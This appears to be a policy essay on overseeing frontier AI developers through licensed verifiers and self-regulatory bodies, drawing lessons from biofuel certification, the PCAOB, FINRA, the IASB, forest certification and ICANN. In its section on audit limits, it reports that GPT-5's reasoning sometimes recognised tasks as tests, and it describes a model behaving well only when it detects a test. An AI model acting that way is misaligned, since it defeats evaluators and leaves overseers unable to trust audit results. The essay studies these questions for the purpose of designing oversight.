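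The Commission recognised the first seven schemes in 2011. This was a quick way to get farms and refineries checked worldwide, since the schemes recruited the auditors and the companies paid for them. But the Commission had examined documents describing how a scheme would work, and had little information about what the auditors did afterwards.

In 2016 the European Court of Auditors reported that the EU's system for certifying sustainable biofuels was not fully reliable. The court found that the European Commission did not supervise how the schemes it had recognised operated, so the Commission could not be sure that they applied the standards presented in their applications. The Commission also had no dedicated complaints system that might have alerted it to problems. Some schemes were not transparent enough, and a few companies had too much influence over the running of others. The Commission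 had not required schemes to check for land disputes or forced and child labour.

One weakness the Court found was that the Commission had recognised schemes without adequate procedures for checking that used cooking oil really was waste. Governments encouraged fuel made from waste, which could count twice towards a country's target under EU rules, so a trader could profit by passing off fresh oil as used. An auditor who looked only at the trader's paperwork might never notice, and the two oils can be hard to tell apart chemically once processed.

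The EU tightened the rules in stages. A 2015 amendment required schemes to report every year on their audits and how they dealt with violations. A 2018 renewable energy law required member states to supervise the certification bodies that employ the auditors. In 2022 the Commission adopted detailed rules on auditors' training and independence, how they conduct audits, and what happens when they find a violation. The EU also set up a database to trace consignments of fuel from their origin, which makes it harder to sell the same litre of sustainable fuel twice.

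These changes fixed obvious gaps but do not seem to have ended the fraud. In 2023 European producers complained about a surge of cheap biodiesel from China and suspected that sellers had mislabelled some of it as waste-based. European officials often cannot repeat a scheme's audits at foreign sites.

The FRONTIER Act has a similar starting point, because an IVO gets its licence by submitting a plan. It improves on the early biofuel system by requiring each report to go directly to the government and by allowing officials to order another assessment, though they might not do so often enough. The EU took years to add supervision it could have required from the start, and certified fuel was already counting towards national targets during that time. AI developers would similarly be releasing models while a government found out which of its verifiers did good work.

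### Whether inspecting auditors improves their work

American financial auditing has had a more active supervisor since 2003. Before then, accounting firms reviewed each other. Around the time Enron collapsed, Deloitte finished reviewing Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, and gave it a clean report. In 2002, Congress responded to the scandal by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit under the SEC that registers, inspects and disciplines the firms that audit listed companies.

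The PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years. Its inspectors pick a sample of a firm's audits, mostly those where they expect problems, then read the working papers and question the staff. They publish the failings they find in individual audits. They keep criticisms of a firm's overall quality controls confidential for a year and publish them only if the firm has not fixed the problems by then, which gives the firm a reason to fix them before the deadline.

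Inspections appear to improve audits. Some of the best evidence comes from foreign companies listed in the United States, because some governments, including China's, long refused to let PCAOB inspectors in. In 2016 the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings.

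A 2020 study by Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings announcements after the PCAOB began inspecting their auditors, which suggests that investors trusted the reported earnings more. Neither study directly measures whether accounts were correct, and countries that admit inspectors differ in other ways from those that refuse them. But both suggest that inspections make audits more reliable, and in the foreign comparison the possibility of an inspection seems to have been enough to change how auditors behaved.

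Two decades of inspection have not made careful audits routine. PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had failed to gather enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits inspected in 2023 and 39% of those inspected in 2024. These rates overstate the problem across all audits because inspectors look for risky ones, and a poor audit does not mean that the accounts were wrong.

Inspected firms also have a reason to find out in advance what inspectors will check. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from people who worked there or had recently left for KPMG. They then reviewed the papers for those audits again before the inspections. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI supervisor that planned to retest certain models would need to keep the list secret, and would face the risk that examiners might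 leak it in the hope of a job at a laboratory that pays several times as much.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for AI, similar to the PCAOB, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would give final approval to its standards. Good evidence from finance supports the idea, but PCAOB inspectors can compare an audit with long-established auditing standards, which AI lacks. An AI inspector could easily tell that a verifier had skipped a test, but would find it much harder to tell that the verifier had run the wrong one.

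Strict inspection can also drive verifiers out of the market. Hundreds of small accounting firms stopped auditing listed companies in the years after the PCAOB began work, and they tended to be worse auditors than the firms that stayed. The financial system could manage without them, but a supervisor with only a few AI verifiers could not easily do without one.

### The access that evaluators have now

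Until recently, developers had considerable control over outside evaluations. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. Such a condition makes a favourable report less persuasive, because readers cannot know what criticism the developer would have allowed.

Developers have since loosened these terms. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

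OpenAI followed in November with agreements to embed assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own conclusions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Working inside a company should help evaluators notice things they would not have known to ask about. An outsider might test a finished model for a week, while an embedded assessor could learn that engineers had switched off a monitoring system during training. But METR has less power than bank examiners do. A bank cannot send its examiners away, and their agency can order the bank to change its practices. METR works inside Anthropic with the company's consent, and its main power is to publish its findings.

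Both companies also rely on METR, which shows how few organisations can do this work. METR has traditionally refused payment from developers for its evaluations, so it lacks the clear financial conflict that Gujarat's auditors had. But it still needs access from developers, who might offer less after a critical report. A law that guaranteed access, as the FRONTIER Act would for IVOs, would remove much of that pressure.

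Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how far a reader can rely on an audit. At the first level, which they consider the best practice as of January 2026, the auditor depends heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, the auditor sees more private information, takes less on trust and looks at risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

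At the fourth and highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither this level nor the third is feasible yet. Both require better technology as well as better access. For example, an auditor would need a way to confirm that the model it tested is the one the company runs, and that the company isn't training another large model elsewhere.

METR's new position at Anthropic looks closer to the second level than to the first, while the OpenAI agreements could fit either level, depending on their scope. Labels like these would help a government write a clearer rule, because "independently audited" can describe anything from a week with a finished model to months inside the company. The proposal's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Fathom, all of which could gain work or influence if auditing spreads. Such interests are hard to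 avoid in a small field, and the paper openly states what auditors cannot yet do.

### What an audit can establish today

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published a critique of OpenAI's federal blueprint, arguing that several of the blueprint's main requirements, including third-party audits and evaluations of severe risks, depend on methods that do not yet exist. The same objection applies to most of the American proposals. Audits can still be useful, but some of the questions that legislators want verifiers to answer are much harder than others.

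Verifiers can already check quite reliably whether a company did what it promised. If a developer's framework says it will test every model for biological risks before release and restrict access to the model's weights (the numerical values that make it work), an auditor can check dates, test records and access logs. Such an audit would catch a developer that skipped a test because a rival was about to release a model. The work requires skills close to those of financial auditors and computer security specialists.

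Verifiers can sometimes also show that a model is dangerous. If testers get it to break into a well-defended computer system, interpreting the result doesn't require a mature science of measurement. If they fail, that is weaker evidence that the model is safe, because they may have had too little time or used poor prompts, and someone may later improve the model's performance by giving it better tools.

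Even when testers do everything right, they cannot rule out rare failures. Suppose a verifier tries 3,000 times to trick a model into giving forbidden help with a weapon, and fails every time. By a standard rule of thumb, the verifier can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 3 divided by 3,000, or 0.1%. If people then make a million similar attempts on the released model, up to 1,000 could succeed. This assumes real attackers are no more inventive than the testers.

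Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. In the 2025 assessment, GPT-5's written reasoning sometimes identified a task as a test and named METR as its likely source. A model that behaves well only when it identifies a task as a test would pass an audit it should fail. Embedded assessors can partly address this problem by studying records of the model's ordinary work inside the company, which outside testers would not see.

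The hardest question is whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the July FRONTIER Act would have IVOs answer it twice a year. Test results cannot settle it. A verifier can state what it tested, what it could not see and which assumptions its conclusion depends on. An elected government or its officials can then decide how much risk to accept. ARI's rule that only the government judges adequacy fits the current state of the science better than the FRONTIER Act's approach.

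A supervisor should revoke the licence of a verifier that fakes a result or ignores an obvious warning. A verifier that used the best available method but missed a danger nobody yet knew how to detect has done nothing wrong, and revoking its licence would teach the others to avoid difficult clients. The July bill treats a failed model as grounds for revocation unless the verifier had already identified the problem, which is too harsh while the methods are so new. A better rule would make revocation depend on whether a competent verifier could have found the problem at the time.

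Audit results should also expire. Brundage and colleagues say that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its model or the software around it, and that findings should lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. The FRONTIER Act partly provides for this by requiring an IVO to report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid. This rule works only if the developer tells the IVO about changes or the IVO has someone inside the company who will notice them.

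## Who pays for the body and who sits on its board

Licensing and inspection can keep verifiers honest, but somebody also has to write the standards that verifiers check against. A developer that dislikes a standard can put pressure on the body that wrote it by withholding money or helping to choose its leaders. A government can limit both kinds of pressure most easily when it first sets up or recognises the body, because nobody yet has a seat to lose.

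### Who can threaten to stop paying

A body funded by donations depends on donors who can stop giving at any time without explanation. In early 2001 the foundation behind the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) asked Enron for $500,000 over five years. Enron's auditor at Arthur Andersen emailed colleagues that Enron's chief accounting officer wanted to know whether a donation would bring any access to the standard-setters. Senator Carl Levin made the email public a year later, after Enron had collapsed.

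In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) credits the 2001 reforms with separating the IASB from the industry that paid for it. The board's members did give up their ties to accounting firms, and they draw salaries from a foundation they do not control. The foundation itself is less separate from the industry because it cannot tax anyone. Some countries collect a levy from their listed companies and pass on a share, the EU gives a grant, and the large accounting firms still make voluntary contributions.

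Public donors can attach conditions too. In 2013 members of the European Parliament tried to make the EU's grant depend on the IASB restoring "prudence" to its basic framework. Prudence is the principle that accountants should be cautious about counting gains. The IASB restored it in 2018, but many investors had asked for the same change, so it is hard to say how much the money mattered.

The Frontier Model Forum relies on member fees. Because membership is voluntary, a company can threaten to leave and stop paying, which gives the largest members the most leverage. FINRA's fees are more secure because brokers must pay them to do business. According to Thomas, these fees support a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's.

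A company that has to pay a regulator's fees still has leverage if it can switch to another regulator. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency, was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised, and a bank could move to a different federal regulator by changing its charter. Washington Mutual supplied 12 to 15% of the agency's fee income in the years before its 2008 collapse, the largest bank failure in American history. A Senate investigation found that examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank over five years, but the agency had done little to make the bank fix them. Congress abolished the agency in 2010.

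Until 2003, FASB's parent foundation took contributions from accounting firms and companies, alongside income from publications. Section 109 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act replaced the contributions with a mandatory levy on listed companies, roughly in proportion to their market value. The SEC describes the levy's purpose as "an independent, stable source of funding". The total cannot exceed the expenses that FASB may recover under its budget. When the SEC reviewed the first levy, the foundation told it that FASB would accept no more contributions from the accounting profession. FASB can still sell publications if the income does not compromise its independence or appear to.

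A levy stops companies from threatening to withhold a body's funding, but it can give the supervisor that power instead. The PCAOB, which inspects auditors, is also funded by a levy under section 109, and the SEC must approve both the levy and the budget. In January 2026 the SEC approved a budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before. Deloitte's *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget* (2026) reports that the levy fell 18.4%, the chairman's pay 52% and the other board members' pay 42%. SEC chairman Paul Atkins called the budget a significant part of the SEC's oversight, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026).

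CFO Dive reported that some observers thought the SEC wanted to limit the PCAOB's enforcement work. The SEC may also have wanted to save money, since the PCAOB's chairman had been earning more than $670,000 a year. FASB is less exposed to this kind of pressure because the Act lets the SEC review its levy but does not require the SEC to approve its budget.

Public grants leave funding decisions with ministers and legislators. In 2024 Congress gave the US AI Safety Institute up to $10 million. In June 2025 the next administration renamed it CAISI, dropping "safety" from the name, and gave it a new mission. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025, with Amazon Web Services and Anthropic among the backers. Grants like these suit research and developing new tests, which a funder can support one project at a time. A body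 that must examine the same companies every year needs steadier funding, and if a government lets those companies add to its grants, they gain some of a donor's leverage.

### One developer's leverage under fees and under a levy

Suppose an AI safety body needs $200 million a year and six developers pay for it in proportion to their revenue. If the largest has 35% of the revenue, it pays $70 million, enough for about 70 engineers at Thomas's benchmark of $1 million each. If membership is voluntary and that developer leaves, the other five must pay 54% more to replace the money or accept a much weaker body. The developer need not threaten openly to leave, because everyone on the staff can work out how much funding the body would lose.

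In April, Thomas proposed that AI companies pay fees directly. By July, Thomas preferred to charge the companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. If they sell $400 billion of computing a year, a 0.05% charge again raises $200 million. A developer that buys a tenth of the computing bears $20 million of the cost and cannot withhold it, because its supplier has to pay. If the developer moved all its computing abroad, the body could make up the lost $20 million by raising the charge to about 0.056%.

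Most of this difference comes from making payment compulsory. If the law required developers to pay fees, the largest could not withhold its $70 million either. A wider base still helps, because six companies that pay the whole bill will resist every increase, possibly from seats on the board that proposes the budget. If one of them went bankrupt, the body could also lose a third of its income. Thomas's charge would also raise money from foreign and open-weight models that run on American infrastructure, although their makers would not have votes in the SRO.

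The levy's base is narrower than it looks, however, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among the largest sellers of computing and also develop frontier models. A developer that owns its data centres may not buy any computing. The statute would have to charge such companies for the estimated value of the computing they use themselves, or the levy would fall mainly on smaller rivals that rent.

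Thomas would have the statute set upper and lower limits for the charge, as a percentage of spending on computing. The lower limit would prevent a hostile supervisor from underfunding the body, and the upper limit would restrain the body's growth. With limits of 0.04% and 0.08%, the body in the example would receive between $160 million and $320 million. The supervisor could cut its income by at most a fifth, which is still enough to match the SEC's cut to the PCAOB's levy.

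The revenue from a percentage charge also depends on the market rather than on the amount of work. If an investment crash halved spending on computing, even the maximum charge would raise only $160 million, while the models already in use would need as much checking as before. A minimum in dollars, adjusted for inflation, would avoid this problem, but the charge might then have to exceed 0.08% in a bad year.

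### Keeping industry money out of the specifications

The Council on Foreign Relations analysts would separate three kinds of work and fund each differently. Only neutral funders from outside the industry would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". Developers would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would do the evaluations. The analysts suggest pairing RAND, which has long experience of classified research, with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

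The plan would let developers spend money where their interests and the public's mostly coincide. A company has little to gain from faulty testing equipment, but a gap in the specification for a biological test could save it a great deal. Writing specifications also costs much less than testing. Thirty well-paid specialists might cost $30 million a year, which a government or a few foundations could afford.

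Finding neutral money may be harder than finding enough of it. Government funding exposes the specification writers to the same political changes that affect CAISI. Some of the largest private donors to AI safety have invested in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, for example, was an early backer of Anthropic. FASB would fail the analysts' test, since the companies that must follow its standards pay for them. But FASB is protected because no company can reduce its bill by complaining about a standard.

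The analysts still have reason to be stricter about AI. Thousands of listed companies share FASB's levy and rarely all want the same thing, while a handful of frontier developers could easily agree on what they want a specification to omit. A levy with a broad base and a fixed formula would probably solve this problem if a legislature passed one. Until then, keeping voluntary contributions away from the specification writers seems sensible.

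For voluntary arrangements, the analysts also propose that each developer sign a single agreement to provide several years of funding and to give evaluators access to its models, including those it uses only internally. A developer that wanted to withdraw either would then have to break the whole agreement publicly.

### FINRA's public governors

Secure funding does little good if the industry chooses the people who spend it. FINRA's predecessor, NASD, was supposed to police Nasdaq dealers, but the dealers had great influence over it. In 1994, when share prices moved in eighths of a dollar, two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, found that dealers almost never quoted odd eighths for 70 of the 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares they studied. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at the expense of investors. After an investigation, the SEC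 required NASD to give the public a majority on its board.

FINRA inherited that arrangement. It lists 22 board seats, with 11 for public governors, 10 for the industry and one for the chief executive. The usual description of 12 public governors and 10 from the industry is right only if it counts the chief executive as a public governor. FINRA had a 12th public seat in 2024, but public governors now hold exactly half the seats, so a chief executive who sided with the industry could produce a tie. In November FINRA asked for an industry majority, which would put public governors in the minority.

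Brokers elect seven of the industry governors, three to represent small firms, one for mid-sized firms and three for large ones. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) counts 156 large firms and 2,847 small ones, so a large firm's vote carries about 18 times as much weight as a small firm's. A candidate the nominating committee passes over can still stand by collecting signatures from 3% of eligible firms, or five large firms or 86 small ones. In an AI body with a dozen members, a single company would be enough to meet that 3% threshold.

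The board appoints the public governors and the other three industry governors from its nominating committee's nominees. All governors serve three-year terms, normally no more than two in a row. The SEC does not choose any governors, but it can remove one for serious misconduct.

A public governor must have no material business relationship with a broker or an SRO, but may have had one in the past. The current public governors include a retired technology chief of Morgan Stanley, a former finance chief of the broker Piper Sandler and two former heads of the SEC division that supervises FINRA. People with such experience know where brokers hide problems, but they may also share the brokers' idea of what is reasonable. That is one way the "composition drift" described by Council on Foreign Relations analysts could happen, with the number of public seats unchanged but the outlook of the people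 in them moving closer to the industry's. An AI statute could require governors to have spent several years away from the industry and to sell their shares in AI companies, but this would exclude many of the few people who understand the work.

### Approving the people who appoint the board

Governments have a more direct say over the IASB, though they don't appoint its members themselves. The trustees of the IFRS Foundation appoint the members, who write the standards. The trustees also raise the money and oversee the process. Since 2009, a Monitoring Board of public authorities, including the SEC, the European Commission and Japan's financial regulator, has approved the trustees' appointments.

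The Monitoring Board can veto appointments of trustees, who are one step removed from the IASB. It can also refer an accounting problem to the trustees and the IASB's chair, who must explain why if the IASB decides not to take it up. It cannot change a standard or dismiss the people who wrote it. Gadinis describes its power as a veto over who sits on the board "and nothing else", which misplaces the veto and leaves out the power to refer problems.

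This protects technical decisions well, because a minister who dislikes a draft standard can do little about it through the Monitoring Board. But it also makes government control very slow. Governments unhappy with the IASB's direction would have to wait for trustees' terms to end, approve different trustees, and then wait for them to appoint different board members. That could take most of a decade, which is too long for AI. A government that copied the design would need some quicker power over the standards themselves.

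### Equal votes for three interests

The Forest Stewardship Council relies on voting rules instead of public appointments. Its members are divided into environmental, social and economic chambers, each with a third of the votes. Within each chamber, members from richer countries hold half the votes and members from poorer countries hold the other half. If 500 timber companies joined, they would dilute the votes within the economic chamber without increasing its share. The chambers also elect equal numbers of directors.

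An AI body could have separate chambers for developers, independent scientists and the affected public. The Council on Foreign Relations analysts want a similar arrangement, with reserved seats for public interest organisations and allied governments. This would partly address the complaint from companies such as Cohere that the largest American developers would write the rules for everyone else.

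However, equal votes favour existing rules. A motion at the Forest Stewardship Council's general assembly needs a majority in each chamber, so companies can block a stricter rule and environmental groups can block a weaker one. That is reasonable in forestry, where the main standards change slowly. In AI, where a test weakens as models improve, a chamber of developers could loosen the standard by blocking updates to it.

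The chambers have not kept every campaign group in the Forest Stewardship Council either. Greenpeace International helped to found the Council but left in 2018, saying that it had become a tool for timber extraction. Most of the Council's income comes from annual fees paid by certified companies, so the economic interests supply much more than a third of the money.

### Thomas's rules for an AI board

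In his April article, Thomas gave each developer a seat on the SRO's board. In July he replaced these with elected seats, because a board with a seat for every firm and enough independent governors would be too large, and because elected governors have less reason to favour a single company. Founding developers might keep their own seats for a transitional period if that were politically necessary to start the SRO.

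Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Hassabis imagined a board of eminent scientists, but Thomas wants people with judgement and political skill who, like activist investors, are used to challenging management. Technical staff would write the rules, and the board would approve them and settle disputes over enforcement.

A committee with an independent majority would nominate each new independent governor. The candidate would need votes from a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent governors. The supervisor could veto the candidate, but the appointment would not require its approval. Terms would be staggered and last more than four years, so no president could replace the whole board in one term, even by vetoing candidates. Only the board could remove a member. Because the first independent governors would have no predecessors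 to vote for them, Congress would name them in the statute or set up a selection committee with representatives of industry, government and civil society.

The need for support from both sides is the weakest part of the design. On a board of seven industry governors and nine independents, any four industry governors could block a candidate whom all nine independents supported. Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry respects, and a board that companies regard as hostile would probably lose their cooperation. But the developers would in effect be choosing their own overseers, and a candidate with a reputation for strictness might never be appointed. FINRA's industry governors do not have this veto, because its board appoints public governors by an ordinary vote.

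A simple remedy would be to drop the separate industry vote and let developers object in writing to the nominating committee. Alternatively, if the two groups did not agree within 90 days, the supervisor could choose from the committee's list. That would break the deadlock but give more influence to the president's appointees, which Thomas particularly wants to avoid.

### Whether a private board is more independent

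The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) explains that anxiety. Congress had allowed presidents to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for reasons such as neglect of duty. On 29 June the Court held, six to three, that this limit was unconstitutional, and it overruled the 1935 case on which the independence of many agencies rested. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The same day, the Court upheld the protection for the Federal Reserve's governors, citing the Fed's distinct history, but a new AI agency would have no such history.

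Gadinis, like Thomas, concludes that a private board would be better protected from White House interference than any agency. Developers could therefore plan on a standard outlasting an election, and a president could not quietly tell the board to approve a favoured company's model.

The argument is weaker than it sounds, because courts look at what a body does as well as what it is called. In a 2010 case about the PCAOB, the Supreme Court treated a body that Congress had labelled a private nonprofit as part of the government, and struck down part of its members' protection from removal. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court has also treated making binding regulations, deciding cases in-house and suing in federal court as executive powers. An AI SRO would exercise at least the first two.

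The Court distinguished the PCAOB from private SROs such as the New York Stock Exchange because the government had created the PCAOB and appointed its members. In an earlier case, it had treated the railway company Amtrak as part of the government because federal law created Amtrak for public purposes and the government kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. Thomas's board would have a good chance of counting as private, since the supervisor could only veto its members. But the more governors a government appoints to prevent capture by the industry, the more likely a court is to place the board under the president.

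The Cato Institute would accept that result for some tasks. It would divide the work and require politically accountable appointment of key officials in any body that can fine companies or block releases. This plan fits the constitutional cases better than a single private board with all the powers, but it gives up most of the independence that Thomas hopes to recover.

Protecting board members from dismissal would not free them from pressure, because the president could still remove the head of the supervising agency, who would approve the SRO's rules and budget. The PCAOB shows how far such control can reach. PCAOB chairs left in 2021 and 2025, each within months of a change of president, and both times the SEC invited candidates for all five seats. A private AI board would be better protected than that, but knowing that the agency head approves the budget could still influence its staff.

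Congress could also give a public agency some protection. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote before a commission can act. On a five-member commission with three members from the president's party, a four-vote rule would require at least one vote from outside that party. The Service notes that such a commission might act slowly or not at all. That might be tolerable for relaxing a safety rule but not for stopping a dangerous release, so the law could require four votes to relax a rule and three to stop a release.

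### Whether an SRO can replace public oversight

Steele, who sees only a narrow role for SROs based on financial history, warns against a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Also writing for the Roosevelt Institute, Wilkins (2026) criticises AI companies in *Fear Itself* for raising the alarm about their own technology while asking for more room to regulate themselves. Wilkins wants democratic oversight in which workers and civil society take part. Writing for the Brookings Institution, Wheeler makes a similar case in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*.

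The financial crisis of 2008 most clearly supports the case against voluntary oversight. From 2004 the SEC supervised the five largest American investment banks under a programme they had chosen to join. By the end of September 2008 Lehman Brothers had gone bankrupt, larger banks had agreed to buy Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had moved under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme and said that "voluntary regulation does not work". Because a public agency ran the programme, its failure is evidence against letting companies opt in, not against private regulators as such.

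Bernard Madoff's fraud, exposed that December, is a more relevant example. Madoff had held senior positions at NASD, and examiners from NASD and FINRA inspected his brokerage for years without discovering the fraud in his investment business. But the SEC did no better. Its inspector general found that it had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had failed to investigate them competently. The SEC's failure and the Office of Thrift Supervision's indulgence of Washington Mutual make it hard to argue from finance that public ownership prevents capture.

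In his defence of self-regulatory organisations (SROs), Thomas argues that every form of regulation can be captured and that technology companies already influence AI policy through lobbying that the public cannot see. He says an SRO would move some of that influence into a formal process with published drafts and outside comment. He adds that the SEC has repeatedly compared SROs with the alternatives and found that their advantages outweigh their weaknesses. The SEC is not neutral, though, because without SROs it would have to do their work itself.

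Thomas also thinks that a small membership makes capture easier to notice, since the supervisor would have only about a dozen companies to watch. Joseph Hoefer of the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy sees the small number as a danger in his Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). He supports an AI SRO but would not let members decide which companies it covers, and would have it expire after five years unless Congress renewed it. Hoefer seems closer to the truth about the small membership, because six companies can agree on what to tell a supervisor more easily than 3,000 can, even though they are also easier to watch.

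Rivalry may limit agreements among members to keep rules lax. Thomas expects members to want their competitors inspected, because each rule costs some companies more than others. If one developer's security was poor, the others would support a rule that exposed it. But rivalry offers little protection when a lax rule saves every member money and the harm falls on outsiders. If a biological test were too easy for all of them, no member would have a commercial reason to complain. Independent governors therefore matter most for the rules that the companies agree on.

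Competitors on a board can also use its rules against outsiders. North Carolina's dental board, where six of the eight members were practising dentists, sent letters ordering non-dentists, who often charged less, to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that a state board controlled by people active in the market it regulates can claim immunity from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article that expects self-regulatory organisations to become a main tool of American AI governance, treats antitrust as the central limit on what they can do. A standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic ran without a public supervisor could face antitrust claims, especially if its rules kept smaller developers out of the market.

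Thomas answers that compliance costs would hardly keep newcomers out, since a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing. That is a fair point about cost, but a rule could also exclude rivals by, for example, requiring security measures that developers of open-weight models cannot apply after publishing the weights. Some such rules may be justified, but a board dominated by companies that sell closed models would be a poor judge of which ones.

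The Roosevelt Institute paper is therefore right that an SRO needs a public authority above it, and Thomas agrees. They disagree more about what to do when that authority is weak. If a president opposed to regulation controlled the supervisor, a purely public system might do very little for four years, while an SRO with secure funding could keep testing models. But only the SRO's independent governors would then be left to resist the industry, which is a strong reason not to let the industry veto their appointment.

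## Steering through a renewable contract, as the United States did with ICANN

A government can also steer a private body through an agreement that expires, because the body has to satisfy the government before each renewal. The United States did this for 18 years with ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names. No statute put ICANN under an American regulator, so the government's influence came from its agreements with ICANN and with the company that edited the root directory, the master list of top-level domains such as .com and .uk.

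### The memorandum and the root contract

In November 1998 the Commerce Department signed a memorandum of understanding with the newly formed ICANN. The department intended to hand the internet's domain name system to the private sector, but first wanted evidence that ICANN could run it. Until then the department kept its oversight, and either side could leave with 120 days' notice. In the memorandum, ICANN (1998) agreed to help design a competitive market in domain names and a procedure for people harmed by its decisions to seek outside review. It also promised not to compete with the companies that sold domain names.

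This influence cost the government little. The department expected to spend $250,000 to $350,000 in the first six months, including half the working time of four or five officials, and it paid ICANN nothing.

The memorandum was due to end in September 2000, but the department kept renewing it, usually for a year at a time. *Commerce Grants ICANN Another Three Years* (Mark, 2003) reported the first longer renewal, and another three-year agreement followed in 2006. At each renewal, the department could revise ICANN's tasks and postpone the independence it had promised.

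The second agreement was a contract, first signed in February 2000, under which ICANN managed the root directory and two other technical registers at no cost to the government. A domain's operator applied to ICANN to change its entry in the directory. ICANN checked the request and sent it to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. NTIA confirmed that ICANN had followed its procedures, then authorised a company, Verisign, to make the change.

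Verisign could not edit the directory without NTIA's written direction. The department had imposed this rule on Verisign's predecessor, Network Solutions, in 1998, partly because officials feared the company might try to take control of the directory. The rule also meant that ICANN needed the American government's consent to put a new domain on the internet, even after approving it.

NTIA's *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal Assessment Report* (2016) describes this role as clerical and says the agency never used its own judgement about the requests. But the Congressional Research Service (2015) noted that the United States had more influence over ICANN than other governments did. A dispute over pornography showed how the United States could use that influence without formally refusing anything.

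### The .xxx dispute

In 2004 the company ICM Registry applied to run .xxx, a domain for pornographic websites. Experts appointed by ICANN advised against it, partly because they doubted that the industry formed the clearly defined community that the rules required. ICANN's board nevertheless voted six to three in June 2005 to negotiate a contract with ICM, according to a review panel's declaration that ICANN (2016) later filed in another case.

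American religious groups objected to .xxx. The Internet Governance Project's *Review of Documents Released under the Freedom of Information Act* (2006) describes how the Commerce Department responded. Officials first told the groups that the department had no say over the substance of domain names. In August, after thousands of emails, the head of NTIA wrote to ICANN asking it to delay. The chair of ICANN's committee of governments sent a similar letter, which ICANN and American officials presented as the reason for the delay, but the documents show that the American letter went out first. Officials then urged other governments to object too. ICANN rejected .xxx in 2006 and again in 2007.

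The Project had long criticized American control, and the documents do not show exactly why the department changed its mind, because officials had redacted many of them. ICANN also had reasons besides American pressure to reject .xxx, since its experts had already found fault with the application and some other governments had their own concerns.

ICM then used the outside review procedure that the 1998 memorandum had asked ICANN to develop. In February 2010 a panel ruled two to one that the board had already found .xxx to meet the criteria in 2005, and had not applied its policies fairly when it reconsidered. The panel also ordered ICANN to reimburse ICM $241,372.46 (CircleID, *XXX Saga Continues*, 2010). ICANN pointed out that the decision was not binding, but the board accepted the panel's main findings that June and approved .xxx in March 2011.

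NTIA disagreed with the approval but let .xxx into the directory. Its head, Lawrence Strickling, explained that it would not serve America's long-term interests for the United States to reverse ICANN's decision on its own. The pressure had delayed .xxx for about six years without stopping it. It also damaged the American claim to be a neutral guardian of the internet. The August 2005 letter came three months before a United Nations summit at which many governments wanted to end American control of the root. They had wanted this before the dispute, but the letter gave them a good example of what they feared.

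### The Affirmation of Commitments and the rejected bid

In September 2009 the US government and ICANN replaced the memorandum with an Affirmation of Commitments, which had no expiry date. The government could no longer threaten not to renew the agreement, but it kept the root contract. In exchange, ICANN promised to remain a nonprofit based in the United States and to serve internet users worldwide, including those who took no part in its work. It also accepted regular reviews of its accountability, its security work, competition in domain names and the public register of domain owners. Other governments, businesses and campaign groups joined the review teams, so ICANN no longer answered only to the US government.

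The root contract came up for renewal in 2012, and NTIA opened it to competition for the first time. ICANN had recently voted to allow hundreds of new domains, and its chairman had left soon afterward to join a company that planned to sell them. NTIA wanted a stronger policy on conflicts of interest and a clearer separation between the staff who made policy and those who managed the directory. In March it announced that no bid met its requirements and cancelled the competition, according to CircleID's *Department of Commerce Cancels IANA Contract RFP* (2012).

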